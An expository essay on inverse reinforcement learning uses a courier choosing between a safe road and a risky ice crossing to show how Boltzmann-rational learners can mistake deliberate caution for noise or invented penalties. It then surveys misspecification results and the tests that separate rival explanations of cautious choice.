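# Telling deliberate caution apart from error when inferring goals from behavior

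## Inferring goals from behavior, and what it means to play safe

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning concerned with inferring what people want from what they do. A program receives a record of someone's decisions, such as the routes a driver took through a city, and searches for a goal that would explain them. Engineers then use that goal to train a machine or to predict what the same person will do somewhere new. However, people do not always choose the option with the best average outcome. When they don't, the program has to treat the choice as either a mistake or deliberate, and people often play safe deliberately.

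### States, actions and rewards

The *demonstrator* is the person whose behavior the program watches. Most work in the field describes the demonstrator's world as a Markov decision process. A *state* is the situation at a given moment. An *action* is something the demonstrator can do in a state, and it leads to new states with certain probabilities. A *reward* is a number attached to a state or an action, higher for better, and the *return* is the total reward over a whole episode. Many papers shrink later rewards a little before adding them up, but this does not affect the discussion here. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every state, the action to take or the probability of taking each one.

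Suppose a courier brings parcels to a village on the far side of a frozen lake. The road around the lake is slow but gives a certain reward of 6. The short cut over the ice gives a reward of 10 if the ice holds, which it does with probability 0.8, and 0 if it gives way and the parcel is lost. The average reward for crossing the lake is therefore 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Both the courier and an observer know these odds. Over a long winter, the observer logs the courier taking the road on 90% of trips and crossing the lake on the other 10%. There is one state and one decision per trip, so reward and return are the same.

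Planning means deriving a policy from rewards, usually the policy with the highest *expected* return, meaning the return averaged over everything chance might do. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), defines the best policy this way. With the courier's payoffs as rewards, a planner picks the lake on every trip. As Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the best policy in a problem like this almost never mixes actions. It is therefore puzzling both that the courier mostly takes the route with the lower average and that the courier does not stick to either route.

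### Planning in reverse

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes ordinary reinforcement learning as a map from a reward function to behavior, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the inverse of that map. IRL infers the reward function from a log of states and actions that doesn't record rewards.

*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) introduced the problem, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented three algorithms for it. Rawat and Rust quote the two uses Ng and Russell had in mind, which were modeling how humans and animals learn and finding a reward function for building an agent that can "behave successfully in a particular domain". If the demonstrator makes mistakes, a good model should reproduce them, but a machine built to help someone should presumably leave them out,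 so it has to identify which actions were mistakes. Econometricians had been working on much the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, studying workers and shoppers rather than pilots and drivers.

Engineers can copy a demonstrator through behavior cloning, which fits a function from states to actions. Gammelli and colleagues explain that small errors add up, so the copy drifts into situations the demonstrator never faced and for which it has no examples. A program that has only learned that the courier detours 90% of the time has no basis for choosing a route when the road floods or the ice thickens. If it has learned the courier's goal instead, it can plan for those conditions. Learning goals also works at scale. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recounts an early success in which researchers recovered a helicopter pilot's preferences over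 24 features of flight, and Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

The inverse problem does not have a single answer. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior, since it makes every policy equally good. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* addresses this by favoring rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. It also assumes that the demonstrator behaves optimally, which fits the courier poorly. If both routes are optimal, they must be worth exactly the same, and the 90/10 split between them is an accident. Real demonstrations often contain such mixtures, so researchers needed a model that allows for imperfect choice.

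### The Boltzmann-rational model

The model that most of them adopted gives every action some chance, and better actions more of it:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing from there, and the sum runs over all available actions. The *rationality coefficient* β measures how reliably the demonstrator takes the better action. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses uniformly at random, and in the limit as β goes to infinity it always picks the best action (*Human irrationality*, 2021).

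Only the difference between the two routes' averages matters for the courier, and here it is 2. The formula gives the lake a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−2β)), which is 50% at β = 0, 73% at β = 0.5, 88% at β = 1 and 98% at β = 2. The size of the gap matters as much as β does. If the lake averaged only 6.2, a courier with β = 1 would cross on 55% of trips instead of 88%. People in this model often make minor mistakes but seldom make serious ones, which is a large part of its appeal.

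The Boltzmann formula also has theoretical support. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls it the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning and traces it to the psychologist Duncan Luce. In 1959, Luce derived it from the condition that adding a third option should not change the ratio between the probabilities of choosing the other two. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives it from the principle of maximum entropy instead. If we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best possible reward by a certain amount on average, the Boltzmann formula describes their behavior with the fewest further assumptions. The smaller the shortfall, the larger β.

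Luce's condition can fail in ordinary cases. If the courier's map gains a second road, around the other shore, with the same length and pay as the first, the combined share of the two detours rises from 12% to 21% at β = 1, although the extra road doesn't benefit the courier. Pitis warns of the same problem with the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Together, the paraphrases receive about 91% of the probability.

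Choices also cannot reveal β on its own. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the formula's predictions unchanged, so the data fix only the product of the two. Saying "this person has β = 1" means nothing until someone has fixed the units of reward. Designers often just pick a value. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian methods, which assign a probability to each candidate reward instead of settling on one, require the designer to specify β. Its experiments, on small grid maps with demonstrators ranging from random to expert, suggest that guessing β a little too low does less damage than guessing a little too high.

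On one reading, the randomness in the formula is error, meaning that the demonstrator aims at the highest expected return and sometimes misses. Rawat and Rust attribute this reading to Bayesian IRL. Economists instead assume that the demonstrator never slips but has reasons the observer cannot see, such as a courier's sore ankle one morning. Because these reasons vary from one occasion to the next, the choices look random from outside. For a single decision, the two readings give identical probabilities. For sequences of decisions, Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves a similar equivalence between the economists' model and the machine-learning version in which the demonstrator values randomness for its own sake, so no log of states and actions can separate those two.

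Neither reading has an obvious place for a steady, deliberate preference for the safer option, so a learner that relies on the formula can misread caution. In the economists' reading, the unseen reasons average to zero, at least in its standard form. In the other, the errors favor no particular kind of action. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) makes the general point that a fixed β treats every departure from the reward as uniform noise rather than a systematic tendency.

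### Risk in numbers

Someone who cares only about the average outcome is *risk-neutral*. A risk-neutral courier prefers the route that averages 8 to the detour, which averages 6. Someone who accepts a lower average in exchange for less exposure to bad outcomes is *risk-averse*. A risk-averse courier may prefer the detour, giving up an average of 8 − 6 = 2 per trip to never lose a parcel.

A common way to describe this is a *utility function*, a curve that turns payoffs or returns into value. The person maximizes average value instead of average payoff. If the curve is concave, meaning that it flattens as payoffs grow, each unit of payoff between 0 and 6 adds more value on average than each unit between 6 and 10, and the person is risk-averse. If the curve is the cube root, the detour is worth ∛6 ≈ 1.82 and the lake 0.8 × ∛10 ≈ 1.72, so this courier takes the detour.

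Not every concave curve leads the courier to take the detour. With a square root, the detour has a utility of 2.45 and the lake 0.8 × 3.16 ≈ 2.53, so the courier crosses. This courier is still risk-averse, since the gamble on the ice is worth only as much as a sure 6.4, well short of its average of 8, but 6.4 is more than the detour's 6. For the cube-root courier, the same gamble is worth a sure 5.12, which is less than 6. A single choice therefore shows only whether someone is cautious enough to turn down a particular gamble.

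None of this is irrational by the standards of decision theory. The classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Pitis takes as a starting point, require a person to maximize the average of some utility, but the utility curve can have any shape.

Another approach keeps the payoffs the same but changes how they are combined. A *risk measure* is a rule that scores an uncertain outcome with one number. The plain average is one such rule. Another is *conditional value at risk* at level α, or CVaR, which is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.4, CVaR averages the worst 40% of crossings, half of which end in the water, so the lake scores (0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 10)/0.4 = 5. The detour scores 6 at every level because all its outcomes are the same. At α = 0.2, CVaR includes only the failures, so the lake scores 0. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and the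 lake scores 8. The two routes tie at α = 0.5, and a courier who uses a smaller α takes the detour.

### Three kinds of caution

In everyday speech, "caution" has at least three meanings. The definitions so far cover only one, which is a dislike of variation in outcomes when the odds are known.

People may also avoid a gamble because they do not know its odds, which economists call *ambiguity aversion*. If the courier has only heard from villagers that the ice holds on 50% to 90% of days, and plans for the worst figure in that range, the lake is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the courier takes the detour, even if they otherwise care only about averages. If a reliable survey put the figure at 80%, the same courier would cross the ice. The survey would not change the choice of the courier with the cube-root curve, who already knew the figure and still disliked the gamble.

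A person who keeps a *safety margin* sets a limit in advance and does not trade it against the prize. The limit might be no ice thinner than ten centimeters, or no route with more than a 5% chance of losing the parcel. The lake route has a 20% chance of loss, so it fails the second rule however large the prize. If the prize for a safe crossing rises from 10 to 100, the cube-root courier switches to the lake, since 0.8 × ∛100 ≈ 3.71 easily beats 1.82, but the courier with the rule stays on the road. People often adopt such rules, which can look stubborn in a single case, because they distrust their own estimates. A limit they would drop for a large enough prize would give little protection against a bad estimate.

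All three couriers could have produced the log with 90% detours, and so could couriers with other motives. More basically, we can't tell from the log which choices were mistakes. If the courier wants the highest average, the detours are mistakes, and the courier erred nine times in ten. The detours lower the average to 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 8 = 6.2 per trip, when always crossing the ice would average 8, so a helpful machine would send the courier over the ice. If the courier wants above all not to lose parcels, the detours are deliberate and the crossings are mistakes, made one time in ten, perhaps on mornings when the courier was late or not paying attention. A helpful machine would then keep the courier off the lake. The same log is therefore compatible with two goals that call for opposite advice.

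## How a standard learner turns caution into noise

Since the Boltzmann formula has no term for a dislike of gambling, a learner built on it can account for the courier's detours in only two ways. It can lower β, which makes the courier look careless, or it can change the rewards, which makes the lake look unattractive. Which one happens depends mostly on what the designer fixes in advance.

### With known payoffs, the detours become noise

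Suppose the designer supplies the payoffs and has the learner estimate only β. Because the lake has the higher average payoff, no β of zero or more gives the detour a probability above 50%, yet the courier takes it 90% of the time. Maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, selects the β that makes the logged choices most probable, which here is 0. A β of 0 means choosing between the routes at random, so the fitted model misses the courier's strong preference for the detour.

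A negative β would fit the lake trips better. At β = −ln(9)/2 ≈ −1.10, the formula gives the detour a probability of exactly 90%. But a negative β describes a person who seeks out the worse option, and such a person would also take a certain 6 over a certain 8.

The courier does nothing of the kind. Suppose that only half of the log consists of lake trips, and that the other half consists of choices between two ordinary roads, one paying a certain 8 and the other a certain 6. The courier takes the 8 on 95% of these. From the road choices alone, the best fit is β = ln(0.95/0.05)/2 = ln(19)/2 ≈ 1.47, which indicates a fairly reliable decision maker. Now pool the two halves. Both kinds of choice have the same gap of 2 between the averages, so the formula has to give the higher average the same probability in both. The best it can do is match the overall share, which is (95% + 10%)/2 = 52.5%:

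$$\hat\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.525}{0.475} \approx 0.05$$

Adding the lake trips has cut the estimate from 1.47 to 0.05. The fitted model is wrong by 42.5 percentage points on both the roads and the lake, in opposite directions. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.05 more precise. A designer who compared the two halves would notice the problem, but one who looked only at β would see a person with almost no ability to choose. A flattening utility curve explains most of the pattern without such a low β. A courier whose utility is the cube root of the payoff, with a single β of about 16 (larger because utilities lie closer together than payoffs), would take the 8 on 95% of road choices and the detour on 82% of lake trips.

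The planner then keeps the payoffs but ignores the estimate of β, which describes the courier's supposed sloppiness and which a machine has no reason to copy. It maximizes the average payoff by crossing the lake on every trip. The courier crossed on only 10% of trips. Since a fifth of crossings fail, the courier lost a parcel on 2% of trips, while the machine loses one on 20%.

A better estimate of β may not help a learner recognize caution. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) recommend giving a person a known goal, recording how well the person pursues it, and fitting a separate β for each type of feedback. In simulations on small grid maps, the fitted value worked better than the default of β = 1 when the simulated people were very noisy or myopic (they cared too little about later rewards). It did not help with optimists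 and pessimists, who plan as if good or bad outcomes were likelier than they really are. For the most extreme of these, no reward made the Boltzmann model fit well. Pessimism is the closest thing to caution in that experiment. A study with seven human participants also favored fitting β, at least for demonstrations given through deliberately slippery controls, but it did not separate caution from other causes of poor performance.

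For the courier, calibrating on road choices gives 1.47, and calibrating on an even mixture gives 0.05. Neither value matches how the courier behaves at the lake, and the higher one leads to a different failure once the learner can adjust the rewards.

### With unknown rewards, the learner invents a penalty

In most IRL, the learner isn't given the payoffs. Suppose it estimates β = 1.47 from the road choices and must then infer what crossing the lake is worth to the courier. For the detour to have a probability of 90%, the lake must be worth ln(9)/1.47 ≈ 1.49 less than the road, which puts it at 4.51. If the learner also knows that a delivery over the ice pays 10 and that the ice holds 80% of the time, it can explain the gap between the expected payoff of 8 and the inferred 4.51 as a penalty of 3.49 for stepping onto the lake.

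This model reproduces both halves of the log exactly, 95% on the roads and 90% at the lake, so no check against the log would show that it is wrong. As long as nothing changes, a machine planning with this reward also takes the road, as the courier would.

In midwinter, the ice is certain to hold. Suppose snow clearing has also raised the road's pay to 7. The courier can now get a certain 10 by crossing or a certain 7 by road, and someone who takes a certain 8 over a certain 6 on 95% of occasions will presumably cross. But the machine calculates the crossing's value as 10 − 3.49 = 6.51 and stays on the road. It treated the courier's response to a gamble as a dislike of ice, so it still subtracts 3.49 when crossing is no longer a gamble.

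The learner could have put the penalty on the lost parcel instead. If a loss counts as −17.46 rather than 0, the lake's average falls by 0.2 × 17.46 ≈ 3.49, and the log fits equally well. This version crosses the safe ice, but it errs elsewhere because it values a delivered parcel 27.46 above a lost one. It would give up 20 to rescue a parcel whose delivery is worth 10.

No amount of data from the same lake can distinguish between the two penalties. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that under the standard models, shifting reward among an action's possible outcomes doesn't change the predicted behavior if the action's average reward stays the same. This is harmless while the odds of those outcomes stay fixed, but once they change, the learned reward may favor the wrong policy, even if the demonstrator fits the model perfectly. Their longer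 paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), proves that after any change in the odds, however small, rewards that fitted the old data equally well can be as far apart as their measure of distance allows. A cautious demonstrator adds a further difficulty, because the courier's attitude to the odds is what carries over from one lake to the next, and the model cannot represent it.

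A high β makes the learner quicker to reject the true payoffs. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when a person's choice has a lower average payoff than the best option, its probability under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. At β = 1.47, a single detour has a probability of 5% under the true payoffs, and nine in a row about two in a trillion, so almost any other reward will seem to fit better. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring on the low side when β is uncertain. A low guess keeps the true payoffs plausible, but it does so by giving less weight to the evidence in the courier's choices.

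Training language models on human comparisons relies on the same assumption. A rater picks one of two responses, and the standard formula for that choice is the Boltzmann model with two options. Much of the work on learning from comparisons sets β to 1, often implicitly. Because training fits the rewards but not β, caution is more likely to turn up as an invented reward than as noise. Suppose raters prefer a hedged answer to a bold one 90% of the time because bold answers are occasionally disastrous. With β = 1, the hedged answer's fitted reward is ln(9) ≈ 2.2 higher, and the trained model may keep hedging even when the answer is certain. Comparisons that cover both uncertain and certain questions could correct this.

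### Which departures the Boltzmann model tolerates

Many departures from the formula do no damage. Skalse and Abate studied a learner that assumes Boltzmann choice, has unlimited data and may choose any reward. They showed that it infers a reward with the same best policies as the true one exactly when two conditions hold for every reward the demonstrator might have. The demonstrator must take every action with some positive probability, and in every state the actions taken most often must be exactly those with the highest expected return. The first condition is close to a technicality, since most sensible algorithms treat an action they never see as rare rather than impossible.

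The second condition can hold even when the formula's predicted choice rates are far off. At β = 1, the formula predicts that a risk-neutral courier will cross the lake on 88% of trips. If the real figure is 55%, the learner gets the size of the preference wrong but still identifies the lake as the better route, which it would not do at 45%. The condition requires only that the courier choose the option with the higher average more than half the time, so even a slight preference for the other option breaks it. The cautious courier chooses that other option 90% of the time, far beyond what the condition allows.

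Getting the full ranking of policies right is much harder. The Boltzmann model does this reliably only if its sole error is a wrong β. Suppose a third route, a steeper short cut, pays 12 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 7.2. A mildly cautious courier might take the lake on 50% of trips, the road on 30% and the steep route on 20%. The learner correctly ranks the lake first, but it ranks the road, which averages 6, above the steep route. If the lake then closes, the learner recommends the road even though the steep route pays more on average.

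The theorem's standard is open to dispute. It defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected return, so a cautious demonstrator counts as a source of error by definition. A learner that infers a reward favoring the road fails the theorem's test but produces a plan the courier would approve of. I would not exactly call either verdict mistaken, because the learned reward does misstate the payoffs and the plan is acceptable, though only until the odds change.

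The other common models do no better. The assumption that demonstrators behave optimally, which early IRL relied on, tolerates no misspecification at all.

### How much a wrong model costs

Theorems of this kind show where inference can fail, but not how badly it fails in typical cases. *Human irrationality* studied this in 2021 by simulating demonstrators with known biases and rewards. The main test used 20 randomly generated worlds, each with ten states and two actions, and 64 candidate rewards. A learner watched up to 30 steps at a time and computed the exact probability of each candidate.

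When the learner wrongly assumed Boltzmann choice with β = 10, the demonstrations could make it confident in a wrong answer, leaving it worse off than a learner that ignored them and kept its initial guess. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. This is encouraging for modeling caution, since nobody will know a courier's exact utility curve.

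A second test world was a frozen lake, a five-by-five grid of ice with holes. Each step goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips sideways, and falling into a hole subtracts 10 from the reward. In one example, a short-sighted demonstrator heads for a nearby reward because the larger one lies beyond its planning horizon. A Boltzmann learner infers that the distant reward can't be much larger. As with the invented penalty, the learner mistakes how the demonstrator decides for what it wants.

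The biases in these simulations included pessimism and a form of loss aversion. The study classifies a demonstrator as irrational whenever its policies earn less than the highest possible average under at least one reward, so it groups deliberate caution with planning errors. The results measure the harm from using the wrong model, which is the same whether the demonstrator departs from the highest average by mistake or by preference.

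A more hopeful result followed a year later. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model of the demonstrator gives a nearly correct reward. Their first theorem says that it need not. In any problem with continuous actions, one can construct a demonstrator arbitrarily close to the assumed model for which the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half the largest possible value. However, the construction alters the demonstrator's behavior at precisely the actions that appear in the data, which real people have no reason to do. Their second theorem rules such cases out and gives a bound:

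$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here θ* is the set of numbers that define the true reward, and θ̃ is the learner's estimate of them. The right-hand side contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the assumed policy π̃ predicts choices drawn from the real policy π*. The constant c comes from strong log-concavity, a condition that roughly requires the probability of each action to vary smoothly with the reward and have a single peak. The theorem also assumes that only one reward fits the data best.

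The bound is useful when the model's predictions are already close to the actual behavior, and for the courier they aren't. With β = 1, the model predicts that the courier crosses on 88% of trips. If the courier crossed on 80%, the divergence would be about 0.027. The courier actually crosses on 10%, which gives a divergence of 1.60, so the theorem permits an error 60 times as large.

Hong and colleagues also ran experiments on grid maps with lava and in Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The simulated demonstrators underestimated how often moves go astray, misjudged the strength of the engines, undervalued later rewards or had not finished learning the game. In each case, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the learner's model of the demonstrator. For a more realistic test, they recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, many of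 whom crashed before moving far enough sideways, and trained a program to imitate them. As they moved the learner's model step by step from near-perfect play toward this imitation, the inferred landing spot gradually became more accurate. None of these demonstrators was cautious in the sense of accepting a lower average reward for greater safety.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate object that several rewards usually fit the data equally well, and that nobody has established whether log-concavity holds in ordinary cases. They also object to measuring error by the distance between reward parameters, because two numerically close rewards can rank all policies in opposite orders. Using a measure based on those rankings, they prove that no continuous model of behavior, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a small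 error after even a tiny change in the demonstrator's policy. A slightly wrong estimate of the odds can be just as damaging, although a wrong β remains harmless.

This is a worst-case result, and it looks severe partly because of how it measures error. The measure rescales all rewards to the same size before comparing them, so ranking two nearly equal options in the wrong order counts as a complete reversal, even if acting on that ranking would lose almost no reward. The experiments suggest that many errors are milder. The choice of measure matters little for the courier, because a 90% preference for the lower average is a large departure under any of them.

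### Learning without a noise model

The more recent *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) drops the Boltzmann formula and does not require errors to follow a particular distribution. It starts from a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best expected return. For each demonstrator, the method keeps every reward under which that demonstrator stays within the limit, and then it intersects the resulting sets.

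In the courier example, suppose the road's payoff is known to be 6 and the lake's average is unknown. Under the true payoffs, the courier earns 6.2 per trip where 8 was possible, a shortfall of 1.8. If the designer sets the limit at 1.8, every lake value from −12 to 8 remains possible, and the true value, 8, is at the very top of that range. If the designer assumes a more competent courier and sets the limit at 0.5, only values from 1 to 6.56 remain, which excludes the true value. To set the limit correctly, the designer has to know how much caution reduces the courier's earnings, which is close to what the learner was supposed to find out.

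To then select one reward from the set, Kim and colleagues choose the one that makes the demonstrators look best compared with a poor baseline, such as random choice. For the courier, with the limit at 1.8, this rule gives −12, a much larger invented penalty than the Boltzmann learner's.

The approach works well when demonstrators lack knowledge. One test used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, and each demonstrator knew the right use of only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the average shortfall of the truly best policy under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a version of maximum-entropy IRL, which extends the Boltzmann model to sequences of actions, the shortfall barely fell, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method tends to assign high reward to whatever demonstrators do often. In a second test, five demonstrators each knew one arithmetic tool, and the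 researchers trained a small language model to score responses. It scored the correct response above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy method.

In both tests the demonstrators had different gaps in their knowledge, so each new demonstrator ruled out rewards that the earlier ones had not. Twenty couriers who all avoid the ice at the same rate would rule out no more rewards than the first one alone.

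## Rival explanations of a cautious choice, and what would separate them

At least seven explanations could each explain why the courier takes a detour on 90% of trips, and a longer log from the same lake would not separate them. To choose between them, an observer has to change something about the trip and see whether the courier changes route.

### Seven ways to prefer the road

| Explanation | The courier prefers the road if | Example |
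|---|---|---|
| Concave utility | utility is x^ρ with ρ below 0.437 | ρ = 1/3, the cube root |
| Focus on bad outcomes | the courier uses CVaR with α below 0.5 | α = 0.4 |
| Pessimistic belief | the courier thinks the ice holds less than 60% of the time | 50% |
| Unseen cost of failure | a lost parcel counts as less than −10 instead of 0 | −15 |
| Cap on failure | the highest failure chance the courier accepts is below 20% | 5% |
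| The courier's own slips | falls cut the chance of a successful crossing below 60% | a fall on 30% of crossings |
| Habit and error | the courier takes the road without thinking on most trips | 89% of trips |

A courier with utility x^ρ prefers a certain 6 to an 80% chance of 10 when 6^ρ > 0.8 × 10^ρ. This simplifies to 0.6^ρ > 0.8, so ρ must be below ln 0.8 / ln 0.6 ≈ 0.437. A courier who cares only about the average payoff needs a success chance of at least 60% to cross, since 0.6 × 10 = 6. A pessimistic courier believes the chance is lower than that, and a clumsy courier's chance really is lower. If the ice holds on 80% of days, a 25% chance of falling reduces the clumsy courier's chance of success to 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. If failure carries an unseen penalty, such as a fine or a customer's anger, the payoff F from failing must satisfy 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × F < 6, so F must be below −10.

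Random error alone cannot produce detours on more than 50% of trips, so habit must explain most of the courier's detours. Suppose the courier repeats the usual route without thinking on some trips and follows the formula with β = 1 on the rest, taking the road detour on 12% of those. For detours to reach 90% overall, the courier must be acting out of habit on about 89% of trips.

Only this last courier makes *improvable choices*, meaning choices that someone with the same information and goals but better reasoning would make differently. The pessimist needs better information rather than better reasoning, and the others are doing what suits them.

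Real couriers may combine several of these. A courier with ρ = 0.6 who thinks the ice holds 70% of the time takes the road, because 0.6^0.6 ≈ 0.74 is more than 0.7. Neither the dislike of risk nor the low estimate would be enough alone. If someone then convinces this courier that the true figure is 80%, the courier starts crossing, and an observer might conclude that a false belief was the only cause and miss the dislike of risk until the ice got a little worse.

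### Changing one thing at a time

The next table lists the route each example courier would prefer after one change. In the fifth test, the courier picks the route for another carrier who never falls. In the last test, the courier makes many unpaid practice crossings, sees what each would have earned, and then returns to paid trips.

| Example courier | Ice certain to hold | True odds announced | All listed payoffs × 10 | Lake prize alone × 10 | Surer-footed carrier | Practice and feedback |
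|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube-root utility | lake | road | road | lake | road | road |
| CVaR, α = 0.4 | lake | road | road | lake | road | road |
| Believes 50% | lake | **lake** | road | lake | road | lake |
| Failure counts as −15 | lake | road | **lake** | lake | road | road |
| Cap of 5% | lake | road | road | **road** | road | road |
| Falls on 30% of crossings | lake | road | road | lake | **lake** | lake if footing improves |
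| Habit | **road** | road | road | road | road | lake |

If the ice is certain to hold and the courier can see that, its condition is no longer a gamble. A courier who still takes the road is following a habit or dislikes ice for reasons other than losing parcels. A courier who falls on more than 40% of crossings would also stay on the road, because even on perfect ice the expected value of crossing would be less than 0.6 × 10 = 6, the value of taking the road.

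If the courier believes the announced odds, hearing them changes the route only for the pessimist. Sometimes an observer can infer beliefs without an announcement. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players in which the reward was known: 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise. Researchers could therefore use the directions of a player's serves to infer how the player thought each direction affected the chance of winning. A tennis game has only two outcomes, so a player wants the highest chance of winning whatever their utility curve. The courier, however, faces three payoffs, 0, 6 and 10, so the shape of the curve matters. A learner that ignored the shape and used β = 1.47, the value from the road choices, would conclude that the courier thinks the ice holds on only 45% of days.

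Multiplying every listed payoff by ten does not change the choice under power utility or CVaR, but it shrinks a fixed unseen cost relative to the prize. The courier for whom failure counts as −15 now compares 60 with 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 15 = 77, and crosses. This test is less reliable than the table suggests, because utility need not be a power curve. A courier who needs the first 6 to buy food and values each further unit at only 0.3 refuses the original gamble, because 0.8 × 7.2 = 5.76 is less than 6, but accepts the larger one. To tell this courier from the one with the unseen cost, the observer would have to find out what happens to each after a lost parcel.

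Raising only the lake's prize identifies the cap. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example in which nothing is random. An expert always chooses a path with a reward of 9 over a shorter one with a reward of 10. Either a ban on the shorter path or a penalty slightly above 1 for taking it would explain this. If the longer path's reward falls far enough, a program that learned the penalty switches to the shorter path, but one that learned the ban does not.

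The cube-root courier and the CVaR courier give the same answers to all six tests, and they start crossing at similar prizes, 11.7 and 12. Changing the odds tells them apart. If the ice holds on 60% of days and the prize is 50, the cube-root courier crosses. The CVaR courier stays on the road whatever the prize, because the worst 40% of crossings are now all failures. Measuring a person's whole *risk envelope*, the set of distorted odds that a risk measure guards against, takes many choices of this kind.

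Practice mainly helps with habit, but it also corrects false beliefs, so it works best after the odds have been announced. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning. They assumed that the learner has *no regret*, meaning that the average amount lost by not taking the best action from the start shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then find the best action by guessing whatever the learner did last. But they proved that no method can reliably recover how much better that action is. If the learner's choices instead settle into the Boltzmann pattern, the observer can work out the sizes of the rewards from the long-run frequencies of those choices, given β and a fixed total for the rewards.

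If the courier still prefers the road after a winter of practice, that is good evidence that the road suits the courier better, but not of how much better. The evidence is weaker if the courier never looks at the posted earnings, because the no-regret assumption doesn't hold for someone who ignores feedback. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with inattention more directly. In its method, the demonstrator gives extra demonstrations while paying attention to particular features of the task. The method assumes that the reward is the same for the original and extra demonstrations, but gives each set its own rationality coefficient for each feature. If the courier starts crossing when asked to think about earnings, the earlier detours probably reflected inattention rather than indifference to money.

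### Caution about one's own slips

Clumsiness needs separate treatment because it can mean that a person and a robot with the same goal should act differently. The courier who falls on 30% of crossings succeeds on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of them and would average 5.6 on the lake. The road's 6 is better, so the courier is right to detour and has no special dislike of risk. A robot with the same goal and perfect balance would average 8 on the lake. If it copied the courier's detour, it would lose an average of 2 per trip.

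The opposite mistake is to give the robot's plan to the human. An assistant that calculated the lake's value as 8 and told the courier to cross would leave the courier 0.4 worse off per trip, with 44% of the parcels lost. A learner must therefore use the courier's chances of success when it infers the goal and the robot's chances when it plans for the robot. The robot's chances may also be worse than the courier's, since a heavy robot might need to avoid ice that a person can walk on safely.

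A small error rate is enough to justify a detour when a task has many steps. If the crossing has ten difficult stretches and the courier has a 2.8% chance of falling on each, the chance of at least one fall is 25%. An observer who watched only a few stretches would probably see no falls and might conclude that the courier was skilled but timid.

The usual formulas handle this badly. In the economists' model that Rawat and Rust present, the value of arriving in a state where several actions are available is

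$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_a \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))$$

The formula's value is never lower than the value of the best action. The model attributes randomness to unseen reasons rather than slips, so adding another possible action always raises the value. Suppose a learner models a possible fall as a choice between a good step worth 10 and a bad step worth 0. For bad steps to occur 30% of the time, β must be about 0.085, and the formula then values the crossing on sound ice at 14.2, although the courier would collect an average of only 7. A learner using this formula would expect clumsiness to make the lake more attractive, so it would have to invent a large penalty to explain why the courier stays away.

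A model of the courier's foresight avoids the problem by averaging over what the courier will actually do, including slips. This requires knowing how often the courier falls, which we can't learn from a log of detours. Sending a surer-footed carrier avoids this requirement, but only if the original courier still chooses the route. If the new carrier chooses it, the utility curve, beliefs and habits behind the choice change too.

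### Why behavior alone is not enough

The tests above compare seven explanations that a person would find plausible. Without such a list, we couldn't determine the courier's goal even from a complete record of behavior. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair made up of a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains everything about how the person decides, including biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with the person's behavior if its planner turns its reward function into the observed policy.

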